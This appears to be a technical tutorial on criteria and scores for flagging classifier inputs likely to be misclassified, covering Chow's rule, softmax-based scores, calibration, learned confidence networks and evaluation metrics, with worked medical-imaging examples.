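# Defining suspicious samples: criteria for flagging inputs that a safety-critical classifier is likely to get wrong

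## What a suspicious sample is

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, trained on thousands of labelled examples until their labels mostly match the given ones. Such a network labels every input it receives, and some of those labels are wrong. Where a wrong label can injure someone, the system needs a second rule that picks out the inputs likely to be mislabelled and sends them to a person or a slower check. An input that this rule picks out is a suspicious sample. The decision to hold it back is a flag, though much of the literature calls it rejection or abstention.

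Thyroid ultrasound is a typical case. Thyroid nodules are common and mostly benign, and a doctor has to decide which ones need a fine-needle biopsy. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell malignant nodules from benign ones. A scan went to a radiologist if the networks disagreed by more than a set amount or if their average probability of cancer fell in a middle band. Every other scan got an automatic suggestion. Of 5,000 stored scans, this rule sent 31% to the radiologist, suggested a biopsy for 60% and suggested none for 9%. Of the 3,574 malignant nodules, 14 were in that 9%, misclassified but not flagged.

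"Mislabelled" can mean two things here. Either the classifier gives a new scan the wrong label, which is a misclassification, or the label stored with a scan in a training or test set is wrong, which is a label error. The same scores help find both, but a flag raised during use concerns misclassification.

### From logits to a label

A neural network processes an input in layers. Near the end it has reduced the scan x to a feature vector h(x), a list of numbers that serves as its internal description of the image. In the network that Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained on small photographs, the list has 512 entries. The last layer turns the feature vector into logits, one raw score zₖ for each class k, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

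pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives a scan a logit of 2.0 for malignant and 0.5 for benign. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the softmax probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the label is "malignant". The larger probability, 0.82, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The difference between the two logits, 1.5, is the logit margin. With two classes, the MSP depends only on this margin, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose two highest logits are equal, and an input that crosses it changes its label.

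Training pushes a classifier's scores toward the true frequencies but doesn't guarantee that they match, so a score of 0.82 may not mean that 82% of scans like this one are malignant. Gogulapati notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident.

### The ideal definition

The inputs worth flagging are the ones that the classifier gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of all inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the classifier's label and Ω(x) is the true one. Any other input is out of model scope, and a perfect monitor would output 1 for every input out of scope and 0 for the rest. An input is out of scope whenever its label is wrong, whatever the reason and however normal the input looks. The scope also depends on the classifier. If a hospital retrains its network, some scans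 enter the scope and others leave it, so a list of suspicious scans made for the old network would be out of date.

Nobody can apply this definition when the classifier is in use, because it requires the true label, Ω(x). A hospital that already had the true label of each new scan would not need the classifier. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about rejection rules, explaining that a perfect rejector would measure how far the learned function departs from the true one at x. Since the true function is unknown, every real rejector is an approximation.

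Once biopsies have settled the labels of a batch of scans, anyone can work out which ones the classifier got wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) marks each wrong prediction 1 and each right one 0, and calls this mark the failure label. The ideal definition therefore can't be used to flag samples in advance, but it is very useful for evaluating rules that flag them.

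The failure label has one weakness, because some inputs have no single true label. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero given everything the input contains. If even a perfect expert could only put the chance that a scan shows a malignancy at 60%, "malignant" may be the best available answer and still be wrong for this patient, and the failure label would record it as an error.

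### The working definition

A system at work can only use what it can compute. Let s(x) be a score that it computes from the input and the network, arranged so that a higher value means a likelier error, and let τ be a threshold. The rule is then:

flag x if s(x) > τ, and otherwise use the label f(x).

A simple choice is s(x) = 1 − MSP. The scan with an MSP of 0.82 scores 0.18, so a threshold of 0.10 flags it and a threshold of 0.25 does not. Gogulapati also gives more suspicious inputs higher scores, whereas Jaeger and colleagues score confidence and filter out inputs that fall below a threshold. The two forms are equivalent, but anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check the sign.

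Whether a scan is suspicious depends on the definition as well as the scan. A definition has to specify the score, the threshold, the reference data and the kind of error it is meant to catch, so that another team can apply it and get the same flags. The reference data are the examples used to set the threshold and, for a score based on distance, the examples from which the distance is measured.

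The reference data are easy to leave out of a definition, but they can greatly change how many samples it flags. Sadib and colleagues tested their thyroid reader on a second public collection of 614 scans, keeping the networks, formulas and thresholds the same. The share of scans sent to the radiologist rose from 31% to 84%. The second collection had a different mix of cases, and its images had been prepared differently. At 84%, the rule is still cautious, but it saves almost no work.

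Overlap between data sets is a less visible problem. A network makes far fewer mistakes on its own training images than on new ones, so a threshold set on training images will be too lenient. Gogulapati used separate photographs for each step: 45,000 to train the network, 2,000 to choose which version to keep, 1,000 to supply reference points for distances, 1,000 to fit the combined scores, 1,000 to set the thresholds, and 10,000 for the final test.

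*When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with only one kind of error, the missed defect. Its networks inspect factory parts for surface defects, and missing one is the more serious mistake, so its rule examines only parts that the network has passed as sound. The paper also uses the phrase "suspicious samples" in both of the senses above. In one place the phrase means outputs that are confidently wrong, which nobody can verify at the time of use. In another it means inputs whose score exceeds 0.2, many of which are sound parts. Keeping the two meanings apart makes it clear that a flag establishes only that a score passed a threshold.

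### How errors come about

Wrong labels have several causes, and a score that responds to one cause may be blind to another.

An input can be ambiguous, meaning that it lacks the information needed to classify it. Weiss and colleagues imagine a cancer classifier that receives an ordinary ultrasound image with too little on it to settle the question. More training would not help. Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the task, so it differs from closeness to a particular network's decision boundary. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images, out of 10,000 in a standard test set of handwritten digits, for which a network's softmax probabilities were most spread out. Judging subjectively by eye, they found only 18 that seemed possibly ambiguous. The others were either not legible as digits or were plain digits that the network handled badly.

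An input can also be unfamiliar. A patient in the same imagined clinic might have an implant. The training images contain hardly any implants, so the network may mistake it for something relevant to cancer. Or the file might not be an ultrasound image at all, in which case no label on the list is right. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists milder examples from driving and robotics, including faulty camera pixels, snow, an overturned truck, and pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer footage.

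A network can also make confident mistakes on familiar inputs, giving the wrong label with a high probability to a clear image that resembles many in its training set. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) traces many errors on familiar data to overfitting, in which a network picks up accidental patterns in its training examples. A rule that relies on the network's own confidence can miss these mistakes. On one set of factory images, the network that Dong and colleagues tested passed 906 parts as sound, but 19 of them had defects. Flagging every passed part with a confidence below 0.95 caught 2 of the 19, so the other 17 had a confidence of 0.95 or more. Dong and colleagues' own score, which compares two maps of the image regions behind the network's output, caught 10. It also flagged 64 sound parts where the confidence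 rule flagged 13, so the comparison does not show how many defects the confidence rule would have caught with the same number of reviews.

Finally, an adversarial error is a misclassification that an attacker causes by making a small change to the input, often one that a person would not notice. Ferreira and colleagues give a physical example, black lines painted on a road so that a car's network detects them as a lane. Surveys classify adversarial examples differently. Hendrickx and colleagues list them among the reasons why an input may differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues define them as modifications of data that does resemble the training data, and expect them to fool general-purpose monitors. The disagreement matters because a measure of unfamiliarity would be a sufficient defence only if the altered inputs lay far from known examples.

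### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Pattern recognition researchers studied part of this problem, under the name rejection, long before deep networks. In 1970 Chow proposed rejecting an input x when P(k|x) < 1 − t for every class k, where t is a threshold. If the probabilities are the true ones, the chance of error on an accepted input is at most t, and no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that this rule assumes all the classes are known in advance, so the only reason to reject an input is ambiguity between them. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson dropped that assumption. They called Chow's rule ambiguity rejection and added distance rejection, which rejects an input that lies too far from all the training examples to belong to any known class.

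Distance rejection needs a quantity of its own. One version averages the distance from x to its k nearest training examples and rejects x if the average is too large. Another, which Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, attribute to the same two authors, puts the threshold on f(x), the overall density of known inputs at x. (This f is a density, not the classifier.) Bayes' formula shows why Chow's probabilities cannot do the same work:

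P(k|x) = p(x|k) · P(k) / f(x)

The density f(x) is the sum of the numerators over all classes, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one but removes the information about how rare the input is. Suppose the two numerators are both 0.2 at a point in a crowded region. Each class gets a probability of 0.5, so the ambiguity rule rejects the input, while the density of 0.4 is too high for the distance rule to reject it. At a point far from everything, the numerators might be 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁵. The first class then gets a probability of 0.999, and the ambiguity rule accepts the input. Only the density, about 10⁻¹², reveals that the input is unusual. Dalitz points out that a designer cannot simply add an "unknown" class, because the training data contain no information about how unknown things are distributed.

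Experiments with neural networks support the distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. According to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a softmax layer can learn to output middling probabilities where classes overlap, but its confidence does not necessarily fall on inputs far from the training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the spread of the softmax probabilities separated ambiguous handwritten digits from clear ones. The density of feature vectors separated digits from pictures of clothing, provided training had kept the feature space well behaved, but it could not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors and found that those best at detecting ambiguous inputs did worse on invalid, unfamiliar and adversarial images, and vice versa.

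So it is no defect in a score that it misses some kinds of error, as long as its definition states which kind it is for. A system that needs wider cover can combine scores. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each input two scores with a threshold each, one for familiarity and one for the likelihood that the label is right, and accept only inputs that pass both. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best rule for a closely related goal, which is to keep errors and unfamiliar inputs low among accepted inputs while still accepting a required share of familiar ones. It flags x when

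r(x) + c · g(x) > λ

where r(x) is the expected error on a familiar input at x, g(x) is the ratio of the density of unfamiliar inputs to that of familiar ones, λ is the threshold, and c is a constant fixed by the relative costs and the required share. A single threshold is enough, then, but it has to act on two quantities. Franc and colleagues also prove that no method can learn this rule reliably from familiar data alone without assumptions about what the unfamiliar data look like. That is a real obstacle, since the unfamiliar inputs that matter tend to be the ones nobody collected. And neither r nor g, as a system would have to estimate them, need register a confident mistake on a familiar input.

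### Out of distribution and out of model scope

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data. Much research on safe classifiers tries to detect such inputs, on the reasoning that a network works well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on others. Out-of-distribution inputs overlap with the inputs a network is likely to get wrong, but the two groups are not identical, as a table for the scan reader shows.

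| | Classifier right (in model scope) | Classifier wrong (out of model scope) |
|---|---|---|
| **In distribution** | An ordinary scan of a malignant nodule gets the label "malignant". No flag needed. | An equally ordinary malignant scan gets the label "benign". A detector of unfamiliar inputs lets the error through. |
| **Out of distribution** | A scan from a new machine is brighter than any in training and still gets the right label. The detector flags it for nothing. | An implant, rare in training, leads to the label "malignant" on a healthy patient. The detector flags it, rightly. |

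The top right cell, which holds familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, is the dangerous one, and it is never quite empty. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and no input can be more familiar than a training image. Inputs in the bottom left cell, which are unfamiliar but classified correctly, waste time and money instead. That cell is empty only when the true class is not one of the classifier's labels, because then no label can be right.

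The border between the two rows is also hard to draw. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. After the first step, the images look different, but the network still classifies most of them correctly. Whether they count as out of distribution is a matter of choice, but each prediction is either right or wrong. This is the main reason to judge a flagging rule by the errors it catches. Jaeger and colleagues likewise argue that a method whose stated purpose is to catch a classifier's failures should be tested on how well it detects those failures, rather than on how well it detects outliers.

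### Five measures on ten predictions

To test a score, we need inputs with known true labels. The table below lists ten invented scans, sorted from least to most suspicious by their score s(x) = 1 − MSP. The classifier got three of them wrong. The last column gives the error rate among all scans from the first row through that one.

| Scan | Score | Classifier's label | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
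| 1 | 0.01 | right | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | right | 0/2 = 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | right | 0/3 = 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | **wrong** | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.09 | right | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.13 | right | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.20 | right | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.28 | **wrong** | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.37 | right | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.46 | **wrong** | 3/10 = 0.300 |

**Coverage** is the share of inputs that the rule does not flag. A threshold of 0.25 flags scans 8, 9 and 10, so coverage is 7/10 = 0.70.

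**Selective risk** is the error rate among the inputs not flagged. At the same threshold, the only wrong label among the seven remaining is scan 4's, which the classifier assigned with high confidence. The selective risk is therefore 1/7 = 0.143, compared with 0.300 when nothing is flagged.

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, and it involves no threshold. The three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. Scan 4 scores higher than three of the correct predictions, scan 8 higher than six, and scan 10 higher than all seven, so the AUROC is 16/21 = 0.762. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. For comparison, Gogulapati measured 0.923 for 1 − MSP on 10,000 photographs.

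**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. With ten scans, it is the mean of the last column, 1.532/10 = 0.153. Lower is better, but a classifier that makes mistakes cannot reach zero. If the three errors were ranked last, the AURC would still be 0.065. A random order would give 0.300 on average.

**FPR95** is the share of correct predictions that the rule flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors. Catching two of the three errors gives only 67%, so the threshold has to drop below 0.06 to catch all three. The rule then also flags scans 5, 6, 7 and 9, which were classified correctly, so the FPR95 is 4/7 = 0.571. A single confident mistake determines this figure, which is why the measure is severe and, on small samples, unstable.

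The measures can disagree. Suppose a slightly worse classifier gives the same scores but also gets scan 9 wrong. The AUROC rises to 21/24 = 0.875 and the FPR95 falls to 3/6 = 0.500. Both measures improve only because the classifier made one more mistake, in a place where mistakes are easy to spot. The AURC worsens, from 0.153 to 0.174. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure because it penalizes both errors that the classifier could have avoided and errors that the flag misses. However, it averages over levels of coverage at which no hospital would run, and they accept that for some uses the selective risk at one chosen coverage is more informative.

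Published figures also depend on conventions. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes AURC as the plain mean above. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, takes the area from a coverage of 1/n to 1 and divides by the width of that range. For the ten scans the two methods give almost the same result, 0.1532 and 0.1535, but without the division the second would give 0.138. The choice of convention matters more for false positive rates. Franc and colleagues treat acceptance as the positive outcome, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the rule accepts. If the same convention is applied to errors, the false positive rate is the share of errors accepted when the rule accepts 95% of the correct predictions. For the ten scans this is two out of three, or 0.667,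 whereas FPR95 as defined above is 0.571.

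## Low confidence as the criterion

A network computes a probability for every class when it labels an input, so the rule that needs the least extra computation is to flag inputs whose highest probability is low. Chow's result gives this rule an unusually strong justification, but only if the network's probabilities match the true class probabilities. In practice they are estimates, and most research on this criterion aims to correct them or extract more information from them.

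### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs Cₑ, a review costs Cᵣ, and the reviewer always finds the right label. Let P(x) be the true probability of the most likely class for input x. A system that uses this class as its label is wrong with probability 1 − P(x), so its expected cost is Cₑ · (1 − P(x)). A flag costs Cᵣ whatever the true label turns out to be. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

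1 − P(x) > Cᵣ / Cₑ

This is Chow's rule, with the cost ratio as the threshold t. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 50, the ratio is 0.02, and the system should flag every input whose most likely class has a probability below 0.98. Accepting a scan without review costs 1.5 on average if that probability is 0.97, which is more than the cost of a review, but only 0.5 if it is 0.99. With two classes, the most likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the rule flags nothing if a review costs more than half as much as an error. The derivation assumes that every error costs the same. If a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm, the thresholds change, as the section on thresholds explains.

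A hospital may be unable to measure the harm of a missed cancer in the same units as a radiologist's time, and so be unable to minimize the total expected loss from errors and flags. It could instead set the highest error rate it will tolerate among unflagged scans and flag as few scans as possible. Or it could set the number of scans its radiologists can read and minimize the error rate among the rest. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three aims lead to the same kind of rule, which flags an input x when r(x), the expected loss from the classifier's label, exceeds a threshold. The rules differ only in the threshold and in a possible random choice for inputs that fall exactly on it. The result also holds for a classifier that does not always pick the most likely class. If all errors carry the same loss, r(x) is proportional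 to the true probability that the chosen label is wrong.

A score therefore need not be a correct probability. It only has to rank inputs in the same order as r(x), because the threshold can be chosen to suit the score. Even the order matters only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two classes and a cost ratio of 0.2, where the rule accepts any label with a probability above 0.8, whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96. When errors have a high cost relative to reviews, however, the cut-off is close to 1, and a small error in the estimate can change the decision. If a network assigns a probability of 0.985 to a scan's label when the true probability is 0.95, a cut-off of 0.98 accepts the label at an expected cost of 2.5, when a review would have cost 1.

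### Three scores from the softmax probabilities

In practice, the network's softmax probabilities pₖ stand in for the true ones. Three scores are common, and a higher value means a more suspicious input in each case:

1 − MSP = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

Entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

DOCTOR = (1 − g) / g, where g = Σₖ pₖ²

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) derive DOCTOR from the best possible detector, which flags x when the true odds of an error exceed a threshold. The true chance of an error is unknown, but they prove that it lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g, give or take a term that grows as the network's probabilities depart from the true ones. If the network's probabilities were true, 1 − g would be the chance that a label drawn at random from them was wrong.

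Here are the three scores for two inputs, A with logits (4.0, 3.5, 0) and B with logits (2.0, 0.9, 0.9).

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 0.615, 0.373, 0.011 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 1 − MSP | 0.385 | 0.400 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| DOCTOR | 0.93 | 1.27 |

All three scores rank B as more suspicious. MSP almost ties the two inputs, while entropy and DOCTOR put them further apart because B's remaining probability is spread over two classes and A's is concentrated on one. If the probabilities are correct, the chance of error is exactly 0.385 for A and 0.400 for B, however the remaining probability is divided. Entropy and DOCTOR can therefore improve on MSP only when the probabilities are wrong in some way that the spread reveals. The logit margin is 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so it ranks A as more suspicious.

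With two classes, the three scores rank inputs identically, since each rises whenever the top probability falls. With more classes the rankings can differ, but in experiments they rarely differ by much. Granese and colleagues measured almost the same AUROC for DOCTOR and MSP on four sets of small images, where the widest gap was 0.940 against 0.938. They found larger gaps on text, such as 0.897 against 0.874 on reviews of fashion products. Better ranking cannot fully explain these gaps, because a second version of their method, (1 − MSP)/MSP, also reached 0.897 on the fashion reviews, though it must rank inputs exactly as MSP does. On one of the image sets, the same version got 0.685 where MSP got 0.938. Something in the calculation other than the scores must account for these differences, possibly the range of thresholds tried, whose effect Granese and colleagues examine separately.

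Later comparisons also found little difference between the three scores. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested them on four collections of action videos, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.006 on each collection. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used images that were blurred, drawn as art or otherwise made harder to classify. DOCTOR's average was slightly below MSP's for all three networks they report in detail (for example, 0.851 against 0.854). A designer who has only the softmax output therefore loses very little by using the simplest score.

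### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bands by MSP, takes the gap between the average MSP and the accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. Calibration matters for Chow's rule because a cut-off of 0.98 corresponds to the stated costs only if predictions with an MSP of 0.98 are right 98% of the time.

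Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive constant T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled examples held out from training. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which suits an overconfident network, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. The predicted labels don't change, because the largest logit stays the largest.

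A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every input an MSP of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5 because right and wrong labels get the same score. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) distinguishes calibration from error detection and adds a separate reliability score to find individual errors after calibration. That score reached an AUROC of 0.801, and at the chosen threshold it caught 72.5% of the errors while flagging 27.0% of the correct predictions. About two-thirds of the flagged predictions were correct. MSP and entropy, computed from the same calibrated probabilities, did about as well, with AUROCs of roughly 0.80.

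Temperature scaling often barely changes the ranking of inputs. With two classes it doesn't change the ranking at all, because the MSP depends only on the logit margin, and dividing every margin by the same T preserves their order. The AUROC and AURC therefore stay the same, and only the threshold moves. With three or more classes the order can change, because T affects how much the lower-ranked classes count. At T = 2, the MSPs of A and B are 0.522 and 0.464, so B is still more suspicious. At T = 0.5 they are 0.731 and 0.819, so A is more suspicious. At low temperatures, classes below the top two have little effect on the MSP, so the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. But A and B were almost tied before scaling, and inputs with clearly different MSPs are less likely to change places.

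*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with written class names, and found that temperature scaling improved MSP only slightly on average. Over 13 datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.818 to 0.820. The largest gain on any one dataset was from 0.881 to 0.904.

A badly calibrated network can gain much more. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) set the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions and measured the share of errors it also accepted. For a network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.41 to 0.03 and the share of errors that DOCTOR accepted from 76.0% to 55.4%. With four networks for smaller images, which started with an ECE of 0.06 or less, the share changed by at most three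 percentage points, and in one case it rose. Fitting T takes little computation, so it is worth doing, but if a network is already close to calibrated, it mainly makes the threshold interpretable.

### Training a second network to estimate confidence

One can train a small second network to predict whether the classifier is right, instead of computing a score by formula. Later methods followed ConfidNet (2019), which keeps the trained classifier fixed and learns to map its feature vector h(x) to a confidence between 0 and 1. The designer must choose the small network's target for each training example. ConfidNet used the true class probability (TCP), the softmax probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.

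True class probability (TCP) is attractive because it is low when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the classifier gives 0.99 to a wrong class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.99 but the TCP is at most 0.01. When the classifier is right, the two are equal. Computing TCP requires the true label, which isn't available for a new input, but a small network may learn to estimate it.

The flaw in TCP is that a correct prediction and an error can have the same value. *TCPα* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens. With K classes, a correct prediction has a TCP of at least 1/K, and an error has a TCP below 1/2, so any value from 1/K up to 1/2 can belong to either. This range widens as K grows. A normalized version, also proposed with ConfidNet, divides TCP by MSP. Every correct prediction then has a target of exactly 1, but an error in which the true class came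 a close second has a target just below 1.

TCPα, the replacement that Singh and colleagues propose, keeps the target of 1 for correct predictions and enlarges the denominator for errors:

TCPα = p\* / (p̂ + p\* + α) for an error

Here p\* and p̂ are the probabilities of the true and predicted classes, and α is a non-negative constant. The table compares the targets for a correct and a wrong prediction when there are three classes and α = 1/3.

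| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | **0.40**, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.55, **0.40**, 0.05 |
| TCP | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| TCP / MSP | 1 | 0.73 |
| TCPα | 1 | 0.31 |

(Bold marks the true class.) Every error is guaranteed to have this gap. Since p̂ is larger than p\*, the target is less than p\*/(2p\* + α). The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p\* is below 1/2 and the target is below 1/(2(1 + α)). For any number of classes, that limit is 0.5 when α is zero and 0.375 when α is 1/3.

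Singh and colleagues tested the target on a classifier that sorts recordings of Indian classical music into 12 ragas, or melodic frameworks. The classifier made about one error for every eight correct predictions. MSP detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.836, and the small network trained on TCPα reached 0.995. Withholding the least confident 8% of predictions raised the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the ragas, from 0.89 to about 0.98.

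The new target, TCPα, accounts for only part of the improvement. Errors are rare in the training data, so Singh and colleagues put about 20 of them into every batch of 64 examples. This raised the old TCP target's score from 0.851 to 0.974, and switching from TCP to TCPα then added only about 0.02. The choice of α looks even less well supported. They report that every positive value beat zero, but in their own results four of the six positive values they tried had a lower AUROC than zero did.

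The proof also doesn't carry over to the score that a system would use, because it guarantees separation only for the targets. These depend on the true labels, and the small network has to estimate them from the feature vector. On a second collection of recordings made under different conditions, the network's AUROC was 0.626, compared with 0.806 for MSP. Training it further on 5% of the labelled examples from the new collection raised its AUROC to 0.982. A learned confidence score can therefore be far better than MSP when there are labelled errors to learn from, but it can be worse after a move to new data. A hospital that changes its scanner would need to label some new scans before relying on such a score.

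### Rel-U and pairs of classes

Entropy and DOCTOR treat all classes alike. If a network often confuses cats with dogs but hardly ever confuses cats with lorries, a probability split between cat and dog ought to be a stronger warning. Rel-U, the score that Dadalto and colleagues propose, learns such differences from past predictions. The quantity 1 − g in DOCTOR is the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of different classes, and Rel-U gives each pair a weight:

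Rel-U = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, with dᵢᵢ = 0

To find the weights, one takes labelled examples that the classifier got wrong and others that it got right, and averages pᵢpⱼ over each group. Up to a common scaling factor,

dᵢⱼ = max(0, λ · average over errors − (1 − λ) · average over correct predictions)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two groups. A pair of classes that often share the probability when the classifier is wrong gets a high weight. If all the weights are 1, the ranking is DOCTOR's. Suppose that past errors almost all confused the first two classes, so that this pair has a weight of 1 and the other two pairs have 0.1. Input A then scores 0.46 and input B 0.27, the reverse of the order that MSP, entropy and DOCTOR gave.

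In Dadalto and colleagues' main test, Rel-U matched or beat DOCTOR on all four networks with standard training. On one of them, Rel-U let through 18.3% of the errors, compared with 21.5% for DOCTOR and 32.7% for MSP, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. They tuned a temperature and a small change to each input for both Rel-U and DOCTOR. Without these adjustments, DOCTOR was ahead on all four networks, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced Rel-U's lead over DOCTOR from 51.7% against 76.0% to 53.0% against 55.4%.

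The later comparison by Lafon and colleagues also gave mixed results. Across their 13 datasets, Rel-U averaged an AUROC of 0.807, slightly below the 0.818 of plain MSP. It was better on four datasets, tied on one and worse on eight. Rel-U scored 0.763 on satellite images, compared with 0.641 for MSP, but only 0.751 on ImageNet, compared with 0.808. One possible reason for the poor result on ImageNet is that 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs, far more than a modest set of errors can cover. That would not explain why Rel-U also did worse than MSP on a dataset with ten classes. The weights seem most promising for a classifier that has few classes, makes the same mistakes repeatedly and has a good record of them, though there is little evidence for this.

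### Classifiers built on vision-language and language models

CLIP isn't trained on a fixed list of classes. It turns an image and each class name into vectors, and a softmax over their similarities gives the probabilities, so all the scores above apply unchanged. In Lafon and colleagues' tests, MSP again did about as well as the alternatives, with an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.816 for DOCTOR and 0.802 for entropy. It did worst where CLIP itself was inaccurate. On the satellite images, CLIP labelled only 35.8% correctly, and MSP's AUROC was 0.641, not far above guessing.

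ViLU trains a small network to predict whether CLIP's label is wrong. The network receives the image's vector, the vector of the predicted class name, and a mixture of the vectors of all the class names, weighted by their relevance to the image. This lets it account for a rival class with a similar meaning, such as "ocean liner" for a container ship. The network is trained on labelled images from each dataset. In its developers' tests on ImageNet, it raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.895 and needed only 2.5% of the available training images to outperform MSP.

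ViLU loses most of its advantage when it isn't trained on examples from the dataset in question. Lafon and colleagues also trained it on 12 million captioned images from the web and applied it unchanged to 12 datasets. They write that it beat MSP on all of them, but in their results its false positive rate is worse than MSP's on four, including a collection of car photographs (84.1% against 73.4%). TCPα showed the same weakness on the raga recordings.

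Another approach keeps MSP as the score but changes what CLIP learns. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the text that accompanies each class name, using between 1 and 16 images per class. It takes several random crops of each image and treats the one that least resembles its class, often just background, as an example that should get low confidence.

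For text, *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested classifiers built on six language models and ranked their predictions by entropy. Probabilities from the models' logits gave an average AUROC of 0.760. The most accurate of the four baseline methods reached 0.584, so its entropy was barely better than chance at identifying its mistakes. The paper's method, M-SMC, reached 0.923.

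Since a more accurate method can have a better AURC without a better ranking, the paper also reports the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ordering with the same number of errors. For the ten scans in the previous section, the excess is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. M-SMC's excess was under 0.004, and every baseline's was 0.11 or more. A team choosing among language-model classifiers therefore cannot assume that the most accurate one will give the most useful flags.

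### Confident errors

All the formulas above give low scores to the confident mistakes described earlier. If a malignant scan is labeled "benign" with a probability of 0.99, then 1 − MSP is 0.01, and entropy and DOCTOR are also close to zero. Rel-U only reweights products of probabilities, and those products are already tiny. A threshold low enough to flag the scan would also flag every correct prediction with a probability below 0.99.

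Some confident errors would occur even if the classifier's probabilities were accurate. If 10,000 scans each have a 0.99 probability of being labelled correctly, about 100 will get the wrong label. With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 50, Chow's rule correctly accepts all the scans, because the errors cost 5,000 and reviewing every scan would cost 10,000. Overconfidence adds errors that the rule would have flagged if the probabilities had been accurate. An attacker can also cause confident errors deliberately, which the section on adversarial tests covers.

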